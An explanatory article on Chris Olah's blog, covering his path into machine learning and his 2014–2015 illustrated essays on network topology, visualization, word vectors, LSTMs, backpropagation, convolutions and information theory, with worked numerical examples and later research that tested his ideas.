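# colah's blog: Chris Olah's essays on neural networks and their influence

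## Chris Olah and his blog

colah's blog is the personal website of Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher from Toronto who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Its core is thirteen illustrated essays that Olah published between April 2014 and October 2015, most of them about neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. In a short biography on the site, Olah describes his work as reverse engineering these networks into algorithms that people can understand, and adds that the blog does not speak for any organisation he belongs to.

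Much of the blog has aged well because it deals with basics, and the mathematics of how a network computes its answer and adjusts itself during training is the same now as in 2014. By March 2017 readers had opened the articles more than two million times, and university courses in several countries were using some of them. Researchers also go back to the essays for early versions of ideas that later appeared in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. The blog had another burst of attention in November 2026. AP, in *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), reported the company's stock market debut on November 19. Nine days later Jay (2026), in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, described a widely shared post on X that attributed Olah's whole career to one good blog.

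### A network small enough to check by hand

A neuron is a unit of a neural network that takes in several numbers and outputs a single number. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, often adds a constant (the bias), and then usually applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

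Take a staircase lamp with one switch upstairs and one downstairs, wired so that the lamp lights when exactly one switch is up. Call the switches x₁ and x₂, with 1 for up and 0 for down. Two neurons read the switches:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A third neuron, which skips the non-linear step, combines them:

y = h₁ − 2h₂

All the weights in the first two neurons equal 1, the second has a bias of −1, and the third has weights of 1 and −2. The first two neurons form a layer, a group of neurons that transforms one list of numbers into another. The third is a layer by itself.

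| Switches (x₁, x₂) | First layer (h₁, h₂) | Output y | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | off |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | on |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | on |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | off |

The second column shows the first layer's representation of the data. A layer's representation is the data as they appear in its outputs, which can be pictured as points in a space with one dimension per neuron. This layer has two neurons, so the space is a plane.

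The picture shows why the network needs its first layer. Plotted by their switch settings, the four cases sit at the corners of a square, with the two "on" cases at opposite corners. A single neuron working from the raw switches can only separate cases with a straight line, and no straight line separates the "on" cases from the "off" cases. (For any weighted sum plus a constant, the values at one pair of opposite corners add up to the same total as the values at the other pair, so the two "on" corners cannot both score above a threshold while the two "off" corners both score below it.) The first layer moves both "on" cases to the same point, (1, 0), and a line can separate that point from the two "off" points. In his 2014 essays, Olah starts from this picture and examines what happens to it when the data are photographs or words.

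In the lamp example, a person picked the weights. Training finds them automatically. It starts from more or less arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the weight on h₂ in the last neuron, call it w, starts at −1.5 when it should be −2. With both switches up, the output is 2 + w = 0.5 instead of 0, and the squared error (2 + w)² is 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2(2 + w), which equals 1. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from w gives −1.6, and the squared error drops to 0.16. Repeating this step moves w closer to −2. The other three cases don't change this weight, because h₂ is zero in all of them.

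A real network goes through the same loop with millions or billions of weights. The lamp network is easy to understand after training because h₁ counts the switches that are up and h₂ rises above zero only when both are up. Training a large network produces the values of its weights but no explanation of what they do.

### From 3D printers to Google

In a 2021 episode of the 80,000 Hours careers podcast, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah explained what drew him to the field. Neural networks could do things that no one knew how to program directly, and nobody could say what was going on inside them. He said that at 19 he could not stop wondering how they worked, and that the question still preoccupied him.

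Olah came to this work indirectly. In 2012, having left university in his first years there, he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 to people under 20 to spend two years on their own projects. He thought the endorsement mattered more than the money, because the adults around him had opposed his plans until an outside body backed them. He spent roughly the first year on 3D printers, designing objects and writing open-source design software, in the hope that a printer able to print most of its own parts would spread cheaply and make many goods close to free. He later thought the progress had been partly an illusion, because the few parts a printer could not make were the hard ones.

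Several things then pushed him toward neural networks. His main collaborator on the printing work dropped out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told him over dinner that the project did not look valuable, though it seemed a good way to build skills. Olah was annoyed at the time but grateful some years later. Michael Nielsen, a writer and physicist living in Toronto, was running seminars as practice for a textbook on neural networks, and he treated Olah much like a graduate student for six months or a year. The timing was lucky, because in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had shown that a large neural network could beat older methods at recognising objects in photographs, and the field was about to grow quickly.

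Olah began writing to laboratories asking to visit. He spent about a week on an email to Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher in Montreal who was looking for doctoral students. Bengio's group accepted him, but he decided not to go. He gave talks on what he called some very modestly interesting results. After one at Google, Jeff Dean, a founder of the company's deep learning group, Google Brain, offered him an internship. The group then had about 30 people. The internship lasted two years and then became a job.

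Olah credits Nielsen, the talks, some careful emails and the small size of the field for getting him into Google. He doesn't list the blog among the reasons, so the popular story of a dropout who blogged his way in does not come from his own account. The blog was more a part of the internship that followed. He helped on various projects, but by his description he spent most of his time trying to work out what networks were doing inside, writing posts about machine learning, and trying many things that failed.

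When asked what others might learn from his experience, Olah credited an unusual combination of skills. He said he was neither an exceptional illustrator nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but for a while was very plausibly the best in the world at "the intersection of machine learning and drawing". In his account, competition is fierce among people with standard skills because schools and employers produce so many of them, whereas there are so many unusual combinations that nobody has most of them. He granted that most of these combinations are also useless, and that picking a useful one takes judgement. Nobody has tested his claim to have been the best, and probably nobody could, but it fits the essays, which mostly presented material available elsewhere with pictures that were mostly new.

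### What is on the site, and how he made it

The home page sorts the essays by type of network, including convolutional and recurrent networks. A convolutional network applies the same small group of neurons to every patch of an image, so it can detect an edge anywhere in the image. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time, carrying information from each item to the next.

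| Group | Essay | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology | April 2014 | How layers reshape data to separate classes |
| General | Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations | July 2014 | How networks turn words into lists of numbers |
| General | Calculus on Computational Graphs | August 2015 | Backpropagation, which finds the error's slope for every weight in one sweep |
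| General | Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming | September 2015 | Likenesses between network designs and a style of programming |
| Recurrent | Understanding LSTM Networks | August 2015 | A recurrent network with a controlled memory |
| Convolutional | Conv Nets: A Modular Perspective | July 2014 | How convolutional networks fit together |
| Convolutional | Understanding Convolutions | July 2014 | The mathematical operation itself |
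| Convolutional | Groups & Group Convolutions | December 2014 | The same operation in abstract algebra |
| Visualization | Visualizing MNIST | October 2014 | Ways to draw high-dimensional data, using images of handwritten digits |
| Visualization | Visualizing Representations | January 2015 | The same methods turned on a network's layers |
| Miscellaneous | Fanfiction, Graphs, and PageRank | July 2014 | Ranking and mapping stories by their links |
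| Miscellaneous | Data.List Recursion Illustrated | February 2015 | Diagrams of list functions in the language Haskell |
| Miscellaneous | Visual Information Theory | October 2015 | Entropy and related quantities in pictures |

Some of these essays were read much more than others. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the LSTM tutorial alone had been read several million times by 2021, and that this made him a little sad. The home page also links to his work on Google's research blog and in *Distill*, the online journal he helped found in March 2017. That month he announced that he would stop writing deep learning articles for his own site.

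The blog is a static site, a set of finished files that a server sends out unchanged. It is hosted on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. Olah built the diagrams himself, and some essays have animations or plots that run in the reader's browser. Readers could attach comments to particular passages. Anyone who found a mistake could also send a pull request, a proposed edit to the underlying files that Olah could review and accept.

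The interactive parts reflect Olah's view that combining web development with science is underrated. He argued on the podcast that machine learning researchers tend to reduce their data to summary statistics because these are easy to put in a line chart, while someone who can build an interactive tool ends up looking at the data differently. *Visualizing MNIST*, for example, shows the individual digits where a paper might have printed an accuracy score.

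Olah described his April 2014 topology essay as an experiment in doing research openly, and it includes conjectures and half-finished thoughts alongside settled mathematics. Later, at Google, he grew interested in open-notebook science, the practice of sharing results while the work is under way, and he saw no downside to doing that with research on how neural networks work internally.

Olah spent between 50 and 200 hours on most of his articles. As his audience grew, he felt he had to meet the same standard every time, so he could not publish a passing thought without a lot of work.

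### Notes on doing research

When Olah returned to the blog a few years later, he deliberately lowered his standard for publishing. *Research Taste Exercises* (January 2021) opens with a warning that it is a rough note he might not stand by after more thought. It discusses research taste, roughly the ability to choose good problems. Taste develops slowly because the real test of an idea is to carry it out, which often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year.

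Most of the exercises trade quality of feedback for quantity. In the first, the researcher lists ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the disagreements. The ratings are much noisier than real results, but they take only an afternoon to get. Another is to watch what happens when somebody else publishes an idea the researcher had but never tried. This can sting, but it tests the idea without the researcher having to do the work, and anyone who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of untried ideas for each one they pursue. Olah also recommends asking colleagues why they work on what they do, reading the history of science, and listing ways one's research community may be wrong.

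The note also describes ways that taste fails. Some people get attached to a problem they came to by circumstance, and he suggests they set aside a week or two every year or two to ask what they would choose if they were starting afresh. Others wait for a brilliant insight before starting hands-on work, and would do better to help on someone else's project first.

Olah added replies from other researchers, a couple of which go against the first exercise. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, wrote that most of his mistakes came from heeding the criticism of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work had begun as something everybody called useless. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose defiance paid off are the ones around to recommend it. Olah's own career gives Szegedy's objection some support. On the podcast he compared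 research to a market that he tries to beat, and said his big bet was that people can genuinely understand neural networks if they put in enough effort. By his account most other researchers were not making that bet, so a typical mentor in 2014 might well have rated it low. The exercise is still useful if the rating starts a discussion, which is how Olah described using it. When mentor and researcher disagree, they talk it over or the researcher runs the experiment. The evidence that any of this works is Olah's impression that such habits helped him and the occasional person he mentored.

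The other well-known late piece, *Do I Need to Go to University?*, dates from May 2020 and answers what may be the question strangers ask him most. Olah asks whether the reader has something more compelling to do. On the podcast a year later, he said more bluntly that almost everyone who writes to him should go, because the alternative demands a great deal of self-discipline with nobody setting deadlines. His test was whether a person had already finished a large project without being made to and could support themselves financially. Most of the Thiel fellows he saw thrive had passed it, and some held degrees before they turned 20. He also thought people underrate one drawback of skipping university, which is that almost every American work visa requires an undergraduate degree. He had got round the rule only through a category for people of "extraordinary ability".

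## The essays on how networks represent data

The lamp network works because its first layer moves points around until a straight line can separate them. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), the earliest of the thirteen essays, Olah asked which rearrangements a layer can and cannot make. He answered with topology, the branch of mathematics that studies the properties of a shape that stretching and bending don't change.

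### A disc inside a ring

Olah's argument starts with a layer that has as many outputs as inputs. The layer turns a list of inputs x into tanh(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights, b is the list of biases, and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Each step is reversible if W is non-singular, which means that multiplying by W doesn't squash the space into fewer dimensions. Subtracting b reverses the addition, and tanh is reversible because it always rises, so no two inputs share an output.

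Each of these steps is continuous in both directions, which makes it a homeomorphism, a map that stretches and squeezes space but never cuts or folds it. A sequence of homeomorphisms is also a homeomorphism, so adding more layers of this kind doesn't let the network cut or fold space.

Suppose class A is a disc of radius 1/3 in the plane, and class B is a ring around it, between 2/3 and 1 from the centre. Suppose every layer has two units. If every W is non-singular, the disc stays inside the ring however distorted both become. A line can't separate them, because the side that holds the whole ring also holds everything the ring encloses. If some W is singular, that layer flattens the plane, points of the disc land on top of points of the ring, and no later layer can separate them. Perfect classification therefore requires a layer with at least three units, regardless of depth.

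Olah trained a network with one hidden layer of two units on these data, and it got stuck at about 80% accuracy. With a third hidden unit the task became trivial, because the network could lift the disc out of the plane and separate it from the ring with a flat cut.

The same thing happens one dimension down, where the numbers are easy to check. Class A is now the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B consists of two pieces, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A single tanh unit keeps numbers in order (or reverses the order), so A stays sandwiched between the two halves of B and no cutoff works. Two units are enough:

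h₁ = s(20(x + 1/2))

h₂ = s(20(x − 1/2))

Here s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which has the same shape as tanh but runs from 0 to 1. The factor of 20 makes each unit switch on steeply, h₁ at −1/2 and h₂ at 1/2.

| Input x | Class | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | B | 0.0025 | 0.0000 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | A | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.9999 |
| 0.8 | B | 1.0000 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |

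The two units bend the straight interval into a path that runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then up to (1, 1). Class A sits at the corner, so the line h₁ − h₂ = 1/2 separates it from class B. The difference h₁ − h₂ stays above 0.96 on all of A and below 0.04 on all of B.

To connect this with photographs, Olah relied on the manifold hypothesis, the claim that natural data lie near curved surfaces of far fewer dimensions than the space that holds them. One reason to believe it is that sliding an object across a photograph, or slowly dimming the light, traces a continuous curve through the space of possible images. Olah also cited Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues, who had found that small patches of images form a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside.

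If the hypothesis is right, a classifier has to separate tangled surfaces. Olah doubted that the surface of cat pictures completely surrounds the surface of dog pictures. He thought it more plausible that such surfaces are linked like higher-dimensional versions of interlocked rings. Two interlocked rings can't be separated in three dimensions without cutting one, but they can in four.

### Testing the argument

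Olah's proof leaves out ReLU, the function max(0, z) from the lamp network, because ReLU sends every negative number to zero and so isn't reversible. Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, proved a theorem that includes ReLU. It covers networks of any depth in which no hidden layer is wider than the input, which must have at least two dimensions. These networks cannot approximate any function that has a level set with a bounded piece, such as a closed loop. A level set is the set of all inputs to which a function gives the same value, like a contour on a map.

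Johnson's proof gives the flat part of ReLU a tiny slope and slightly changes any singular weights, which makes both reversible while barely changing the network's outputs. Every contour of the altered network extends to infinity, and Johnson showed that this still holds as the changes shrink to zero. A function that separates the disc from the ring needs a closed contour between them, so a network of width two cannot separate them even with ReLU.

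Trained networks with wider layers can change the topology of their data. In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) studied networks that separated two classes of points with no errors on the training data and almost none (about 0.01%) on new data. After each layer, they measured each class's Betti numbers, which count its separate pieces and its holes of various dimensions. These counts fell towards the minimum through the network, and faster with ReLU than with tanh. The equal-width, reversible layers in Olah's proof are homeomorphisms, which never change Betti numbers, so they are a poor model of what these networks do from end to end.

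Betti numbers don't capture what made Olah's example difficult, though, which is that the ring surrounds the disc. The disc has one piece and no holes, and the ring has one piece and one hole, wherever the disc is. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, used the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. For two interlocked rings it is 1 or −1, depending on the directions chosen. For two curves on opposite sides of a plane it is 0, so a network has to change the number to 0 to separate the rings.

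Ren and Lim proved that an ordinary network no wider than its input can't do so if its non-linear function is monotonic, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling. ReLU and tanh are both monotonic. In the proof, they slide every point in a straight line from its position before the non-linear step to its position after. A rising function keeps two different numbers in order during the slide, so points from the two rings can't collide and the linking number can't change. The disc and ring are the two-dimensional case of the same result.

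Escaping the obstacle takes a fold, and a common piece of engineering supplies one. A skip connection adds a layer's input back to its output, and with it a single ReLU unit can compute the absolute value:

|x| = x + 2 max(0, −x)

In the one-dimensional example, this folds the number line at zero. Class A lands between 0 and 1/3 and both halves of B land between 2/3 and 1, so a cutoff at 1/2 separates them without a second unit. The disc and ring need two folds, one for each coordinate. After folding, a point's coordinates add up to less than 0.48 if it came from the disc and more than 0.66 if it came from the ring, so a straight line separates them at width two.

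Ren and Lim also showed that attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words, can make a similar fold. GELU, a function that dips slightly before it rises, can do so too. It is standard in transformers, the design behind current language models. Adding one unit of width also removes the obstacle. The 2014 theorem still holds, but few modern networks meet its conditions.

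Even a network that meets the theorem's conditions may lose little accuracy. Ren and Lim trained networks three units wide on 6,000 points from two thickened, interlocked rings, with 30 random starts at each depth. Plain ReLU networks never got above 92.8%, but networks with skip connections reached 100% in their best run at every depth from three to eight layers. The theorem rules out a perfect score, but a network can still get a good one by making mistakes only where the rings pass close to each other.

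The evidence from photographs is weaker. Ren and Lim looked for links between classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images of 3,072 numbers each. On deer and dogs, which their method marked as linked, the best network with a non-monotonic function scored 1.2 percentage points higher than the best with a monotonic one. On frogs and ships, which it marked as mostly unlinked, the gap was 0.1 points. Skip connections made the advantage disappear, as the theory predicts. But the method first compresses the images to three dimensions, and curves that are not linked in 3,072 dimensions can look linked in three. Ren and Lim call the result correlational and make no claim about links among the full images.

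Olah had seen in 2014 that the obstacle might not matter much. A network could stretch the tangled region very thin and misclassify only the few points in it. He conceded that this might give arbitrarily good results, but he suspected that such cheating would turn out to be a dead end. He also doubted that standard layers were good at manipulating manifolds, and he proposed a new kind that would move points in learned directions.

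He also suspected that requiring a straight line between classes was too strict. As an alternative, he tried nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new point the class of the known examples closest to it. He took networks with 1% error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and replaced their last layer with a nearest-neighbour rule. Error fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. But networks he trained for nearest-neighbour classification from the start had 4 to 5% error. Olah had put very little effort into tuning them, so the comparison doesn't rule out the idea, which he still liked on aesthetic grounds. But the essay's practical advice had much weaker support than its theorem, and the folds that solve his disc-and-ring problem came from features that engineers had adopted for other reasons.

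### Pictures of high-dimensional spaces

A layer's representation is easy to plot when the layer has only two or three neurons, but an MNIST digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes it a point in 784 dimensions. In *Visualizing MNIST* (2014), Olah compared ways to show such data in two dimensions, each of which keeps one kind of structure at the expense of others. By then he was treating the manifold hypothesis as one popular theory among several. In a rival theory, the data formed blobs with tentacles, and he wrote that no one really knew.

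Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the angle from which the points look most spread out. Each axis is a fixed weighting of the pixels, so it can be interpreted. On MNIST, ones tend to fall on the left of the horizontal axis and zeros on the right. But PCA can only rotate the data and project it onto fewer dimensions, and most of the other digits overlap.

Another method, multidimensional scaling, tries to keep every distance the same as in the original space. It starts from a random arrangement and moves the points to reduce the cost

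C = Σ (d* − d)²

where d* is the original distance between two points, d is their distance on the page, and the sum runs over all pairs. The cost never reaches zero, because two dimensions don't have enough room. Pixel distances are also a blunt measure of likeness. In Olah's example, two similar digits were 4.53 apart and two very different ones only 12.0.

The most popular method in deep learning at the time was t-SNE, which is designed mainly to keep each point near its original neighbours. It splits MNIST into clear clusters, and inside the cluster of ones the digits run in order from forward-leaning to backward-leaning. But it can also show divisions that aren't in the data. In one of Olah's plots, the zeros form two clusters only because a group of sixes got stuck between them while the algorithm was moving points. In *Visualizing Representations* (2015), Olah warned that the axes of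 a t-SNE plot have no real meaning, and that a reader can rely only on which points are close together.

That essay applied the same tools to the inside of networks. Ilya Sutskever and colleagues had built a system that converted an English sentence into a single list of numbers and then produced a French translation from it. When Olah plotted those lists with t-SNE, the sentences unexpectedly grouped mainly by their first word. He offered possible explanations but didn't test them. One was that the system needed information about the first word most because it was about to output the first French word.

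He also wanted to compare whole networks. Two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so comparing their neurons' outputs directly is useless. Olah instead compared the distances between data points inside each network. The lamp network's first layer places its four cases at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Swapping the two neurons moves them to (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2), but the six distances between cases stay at 1, 1, √5, 0, √2 and √2. A network's list of distances can be treated as the coordinates of a single point, and t-SNE can then draw a map of many networks. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, named this use of t-SNE "meta-SNE".

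Olah imagined watching a network move across the map during training, towards earlier networks that had succeeded or towards ones that had failed, but he did not report trying this. The method also counts some differences that do not affect a network's answers. For example, doubling h₁ in the lamp network and halving the weight on it in the next layer changes most of the distances but none of the answers.

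Olah's September 2015 essay, *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming*, compared representations to types in computer programs. A type, such as "whole number" or "text", determines how a program interprets a string of bits, and two functions fit together only if one produces the type that the other takes as input. Olah argued that representations play the same role between layers. A layer receives sensible input only if the layer before it uses the representation that the two learned together during training.

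Olah also matched whole network designs to standard operations on lists. A recurrent network that reads a sentence into a single representation works like a fold, which combines the items of a list one at a time into one result. Haskell programmers have since written code that runs and trains simple networks using folds and their reverse, unfolds. The analogy is useful for describing how networks fit together, but the representations inside a trained network, unlike the types in a program, have no written definition that a programmer can read.

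### Concepts as directions

In his July 2014 essay on natural language processing (NLP), *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations*, Olah explained word vectors. A word vector is a list of perhaps a couple of hundred numbers that a network assigns to a word. One way to produce these vectors is to train a network to tell real five-word phrases from phrases in which one word has been replaced with a random one. Words that fit in the same places end up with similar vectors.

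Researchers had found that the differences between vectors also carry meaning:

woman − man ≈ queen − king

In a made-up example with two coordinates, the first for royalty and the second for gender, man is at (0, 0), woman at (0, 1), king at (1, 0) and queen at (1, 1). Woman minus man and queen minus king both equal (0, 1), so gender is a direction, and the same step leads from man to woman and from king to queen. The difference between uncle and aunt is similar. Olah stressed that these regularities were side effects, since nobody had trained the networks to produce them.

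Finding queen near king − man + woman is weak evidence for a gender direction, because queen is already close to king. In *Failing Word Analogies*, a tutorial from the chatbot software maker Rasa, king − slow + fast lands closer to queen than king − man + woman does. The nearest words to king − slow + fast were king, kings and queen, in that order, though this is only one case from one set of vectors.

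In 2015 Olah tried using the directions to study culture. He took the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" in a model trained on Wikipedia, and looked for the words furthest along it in each direction. Many words at the masculine end were about the military, leadership and sport, while many at the feminine end were about reproduction, romance and healthcare. He attributed this to how people use language, and noted that the results depend on the text and the model. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) reported gender stereotypes "to a disturbing extent" in vectors trained on Google News articles, and warned that the wide use of such vectors could amplify these stereotypes.

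In May 2025, Olah joined a discussion on the forum Hacker News about *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), a blog post based on his 2014 essay. He wrote that he had tried very hard to use topology to understand networks, citing the two visualization essays as examples, but after a decade had not "gotten that much traction out of it". He reported much more success with circuits, which are networks of connected concepts, and with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of a layer's outputs.

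Part of the reason may be that topology discards too much. A homeomorphism can bend a straight line into almost any curve and move nearby points far apart, so topology ignores direction and distance, which word vectors depend on. Another commenter in the thread, srean, gave the example of telling a tabby cat from a tiger, where it would be foolish to ignore scale.

Olah added that linear representations do not necessarily conflict with the manifold hypothesis. Both can hold, as in the two-unit network from his topology essay. Its data lie on a manifold, a bent one-dimensional path through the plane, and membership of class A corresponds to a single direction, in which h₁ rises and h₂ falls.

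## The tutorials and the case for better explanation

*Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015) is the most-read essay on the blog. It is a tutorial on the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Olah drew the network and explained it one piece at a time, without reporting any new results. He used much the same method in his tutorials on other subjects.

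### How an LSTM keeps a memory

At each step of a sequence, a plain recurrent network joins its previous output h to the current input x, end to end, and computes a new output:

new h = tanh(W[h, x] + b)

The network carries forward only that output, so every step rewrites its whole memory. This works for predicting the last word of "the clouds are in the sky", where the clue is a few words back. In another of Olah's examples, a text begins with "I grew up in France" and much later reaches "I speak fluent", where predicting "French" depends on the earlier mention of France.

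Olah wrote that plain recurrent networks could in theory use information from many steps earlier, if a person picked the weights, but didn't seem to learn to do so in practice. He cited older papers for the reasons. Training needs the slope of the error with respect to the earlier input, and that slope is a product with one factor for each step. If every factor is 0.5, the product after 20 steps is about one millionth, so an early word has almost no effect on how the weights change.

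An LSTM has a separate memory, C, which Olah compared to a conveyor belt running through all the steps. Gates control what enters and leaves this memory. A gate is a layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The network multiplies other numbers by these outputs, so an output of 0 blocks a number and an output of 1 lets it through.

Olah's running example is a network that predicts the next word of a text and stores the gender of the current subject so it can choose the right pronouns. The table shows one number in the network's memory through one step. Its old value is 2, and the gate values are made up.

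| Part | Equation | Use in the language example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | f = s(W₁[h, x] + b₁) | How much of the old subject's gender to keep | 0.9 |
| Input gate | i = s(W₂[h, x] + b₂) | How much new information to store | 0.5 |
| Candidate | g = tanh(W₃[h, x] + b₃) | The new subject's gender | −0.4 |
| Cell update | new C = f × C + i × g | The memory after this word | 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6 |
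| Output gate | o = s(W₄[h, x] + b₄) | How much of the memory to use now | 0.5 |
| Output | new h = o × tanh(new C) | A hint about the next word, such as whether a verb should be plural | 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46 |

A forget gate of 0.9 keeps most of the old value. If the text had just moved to a new subject, a well-trained network would set the gate close to 0.

The cell update helps with distant information. It multiplies the old memory by the forget gate and adds another number, so the slope for each step along this direct path is the forget gate itself. After 20 steps, about 12% of the slope is left with the gate at 0.9, and about 82% at 0.99. Olah wrote that LSTMs "don't have this problem", which is true only if the network learns to hold its forget gates near 1. He left this calculation out, so the essay is better at explaining how an LSTM works than why it is easier to train.

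An LSTM looks forbidding when written as six equations. Olah first shows a diagram of the whole LSTM, explains its symbols, and tells the reader not to worry about the details yet. He then repeats the diagram for each step with only the relevant part highlighted, puts the equation next to it, and says what the step would do in the language example. He practised the explanation on two seminar groups before publishing it, and he thanked the neural network researcher Kyunghyun Cho for detailed correspondence about the diagrams.

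Olah then used the same diagram to explain variants of the design. In one, the network stores new information only where it erases old information, so the input gate is always 1 − f. In the worked example, this would make the input gate 0.1 and the new memory 1.76. Olah cited a comparison that found the popular variants all performed about equally well.

Olah ended his essay on LSTMs by naming attention as the likely next big step. Transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence, have since displaced LSTMs in language models.

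### Slopes, dropped balls and short codes

Four days after the LSTM tutorial, Olah published *Calculus on Computational Graphs* (2015). It explains backpropagation, the method that computes the slopes used to train a neural network. His example is e = (a + b)(b + 1), with a = 2 and b = 1. He names the intermediate results, c = a + b = 3 and d = b + 1 = 2, and draws the calculation as a graph with arrows from each number to the ones that depend on it.

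The calculation works backwards from e = cd. Since d is 2, a small increase in c raises e by twice as much, and since c is 3, a small increase in d raises e by three times as much. The input a affects e only through c, so the slope of e with respect to a is 2. The input b affects e through both c and d, so the slope with respect to b is 2 + 3 = 5. As a check, raising b from 1 to 1.01 raises e from 6 to 3.01 × 2.01 = 6.0501, which is about 5 times the increase in b.

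One backward pass gives both slopes. A forward pass gives the slope for only one input, so this example would need two forward passes, and a network with a million weights would need a million. Olah admitted that backpropagation can look trivial once someone has explained it, since it is the chain rule from a first calculus course. He thought people took so long to find it because the problem was circular. Nobody would look for a fast way to compute slopes unless they thought slopes were the right way to train a network, and they would think that only if they knew slopes could be computed quickly.

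In *Understanding Convolutions* (2014), the example is a ball. Someone drops it, it rolls some distance, and they drop it again from above the place where it stopped. If f(a) is the chance that it rolls a distance a the first time and g(b) the chance that it rolls b the second time, the chance of a total distance c is

(f ∗ g)(c) = Σ f(a) g(b), over all a and b with a + b = c

For a total of 3, the sum is f(0)g(3) + f(1)g(2) + f(2)g(1) + f(3)g(0). If each drop rolls the ball either 1 or 2 units with equal chance, only the two middle terms are nonzero, and the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

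Convolution on an image means sliding a small grid of weights over every position and adding up the weighted pixels at each one. Nine equal weights of 1/9 blur the picture, and weights of −1 and 1 on neighbouring pixels pick out edges. A convolutional network does the same with weights it learns.

Textbooks usually replace b with c − a and sum over a alone. Olah preferred to keep both a and b, because this makes it obvious that the order of the two drops doesn't matter. His December 2014 essay extends the formula to groups, which are collections of moves that one can combine and undo. For example, if a dial turns in steps of 90 degrees, the chance that two random turns bring it back to where it started is f(0)g(0) + f(90)g(270) + f(180)g(180) + f(270)g(90). This is the ball formula with turns in place of distances.

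Cohen and Welling built networks on this generalisation in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016). Their version looks for each pattern in four orientations as well as at every position. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, its error rate was 2.5%, compared with 7.0% for an ordinary convolutional network. Cohen and Welling thanked Olah and four other researchers for helpful discussions.

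*Visual Information Theory* (2015) shows entropy as an area. Olah's imaginary friend Bob talks only about animals and sends his words as bits, which cost Olah $5 each. Because Bob mostly talks about dogs, giving "dog" a shorter code than his other three words costs less on average than giving all four words two bits each.

| Word | Frequency | Obvious code | Better code | Frequency × length of better code |
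|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1/2 | 00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| cat | 1/4 | 01 | 10 | 0.5 |
| fish | 1/8 | 10 | 110 | 0.375 |
| bird | 1/8 | 11 | 111 | 0.375 |

Olah draws each word as a rectangle whose height is its frequency and whose width is the length of its codeword. The total area is the average number of bits per word, which is 2 for the obvious code and 1.75 for the better one.

No code can do better with these frequencies. To keep messages unambiguous, no codeword may be the beginning of another, so choosing 0 for "dog" uses up half of all possible codewords. The code for "cat" uses up a quarter and the others an eighth each, which leaves nothing. Olah proves, again with rectangles, that the best plan is to spend this budget in proportion to each word's frequency p. A word then gets log₂(1/p) bits, and the average is the entropy:

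H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

Bob's wife Alice uses the same words but talks more about cats. When she borrows Bob's code, her messages average 2.25 bits per word, while a code designed for her would average only 1.75. The 2.25 is a cross-entropy, which language models are usually trained to minimise.

### What the readership figures measure

In *Research Debt* (2017), Olah and Shan Carter, a designer and researcher at Google Brain, wrote that Olah's average post had more than 100,000 readers. That figure and the several million reads of the LSTM essay come from Olah, and neither measures how much readers learned.

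Teachers seem to have found the LSTM essay useful, since courses at Stanford and Northeastern University kept copies among their materials. The Stanford copy shows 308 reader comments. An online catalogue of machine learning papers lists the essay with a ready-made citation, as it would a journal article.

Evidence from learners is more anecdotal. In *How does the summation range change with this substitution?*, a thread on the forum of the online course fast.ai, a student got stuck where Olah's convolution essay replaces b with c − a. The essay went through that line of algebra too quickly for the student to see how a sum over pairs had become a sum over a, but Olah's picture of the same step, later in the essay, explained it.

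### Research debt

Olah and Carter compare learning a field to climbing a mountain. Each generation of researchers climbs to the top and adds more stones, so the next has further to go. Olah and Carter think much of the climb is unnecessary, though researchers tend to take pride in it. They call the unnecessary part research debt, after technical debt, the programmers' term for the extra work that hastily written code creates later.

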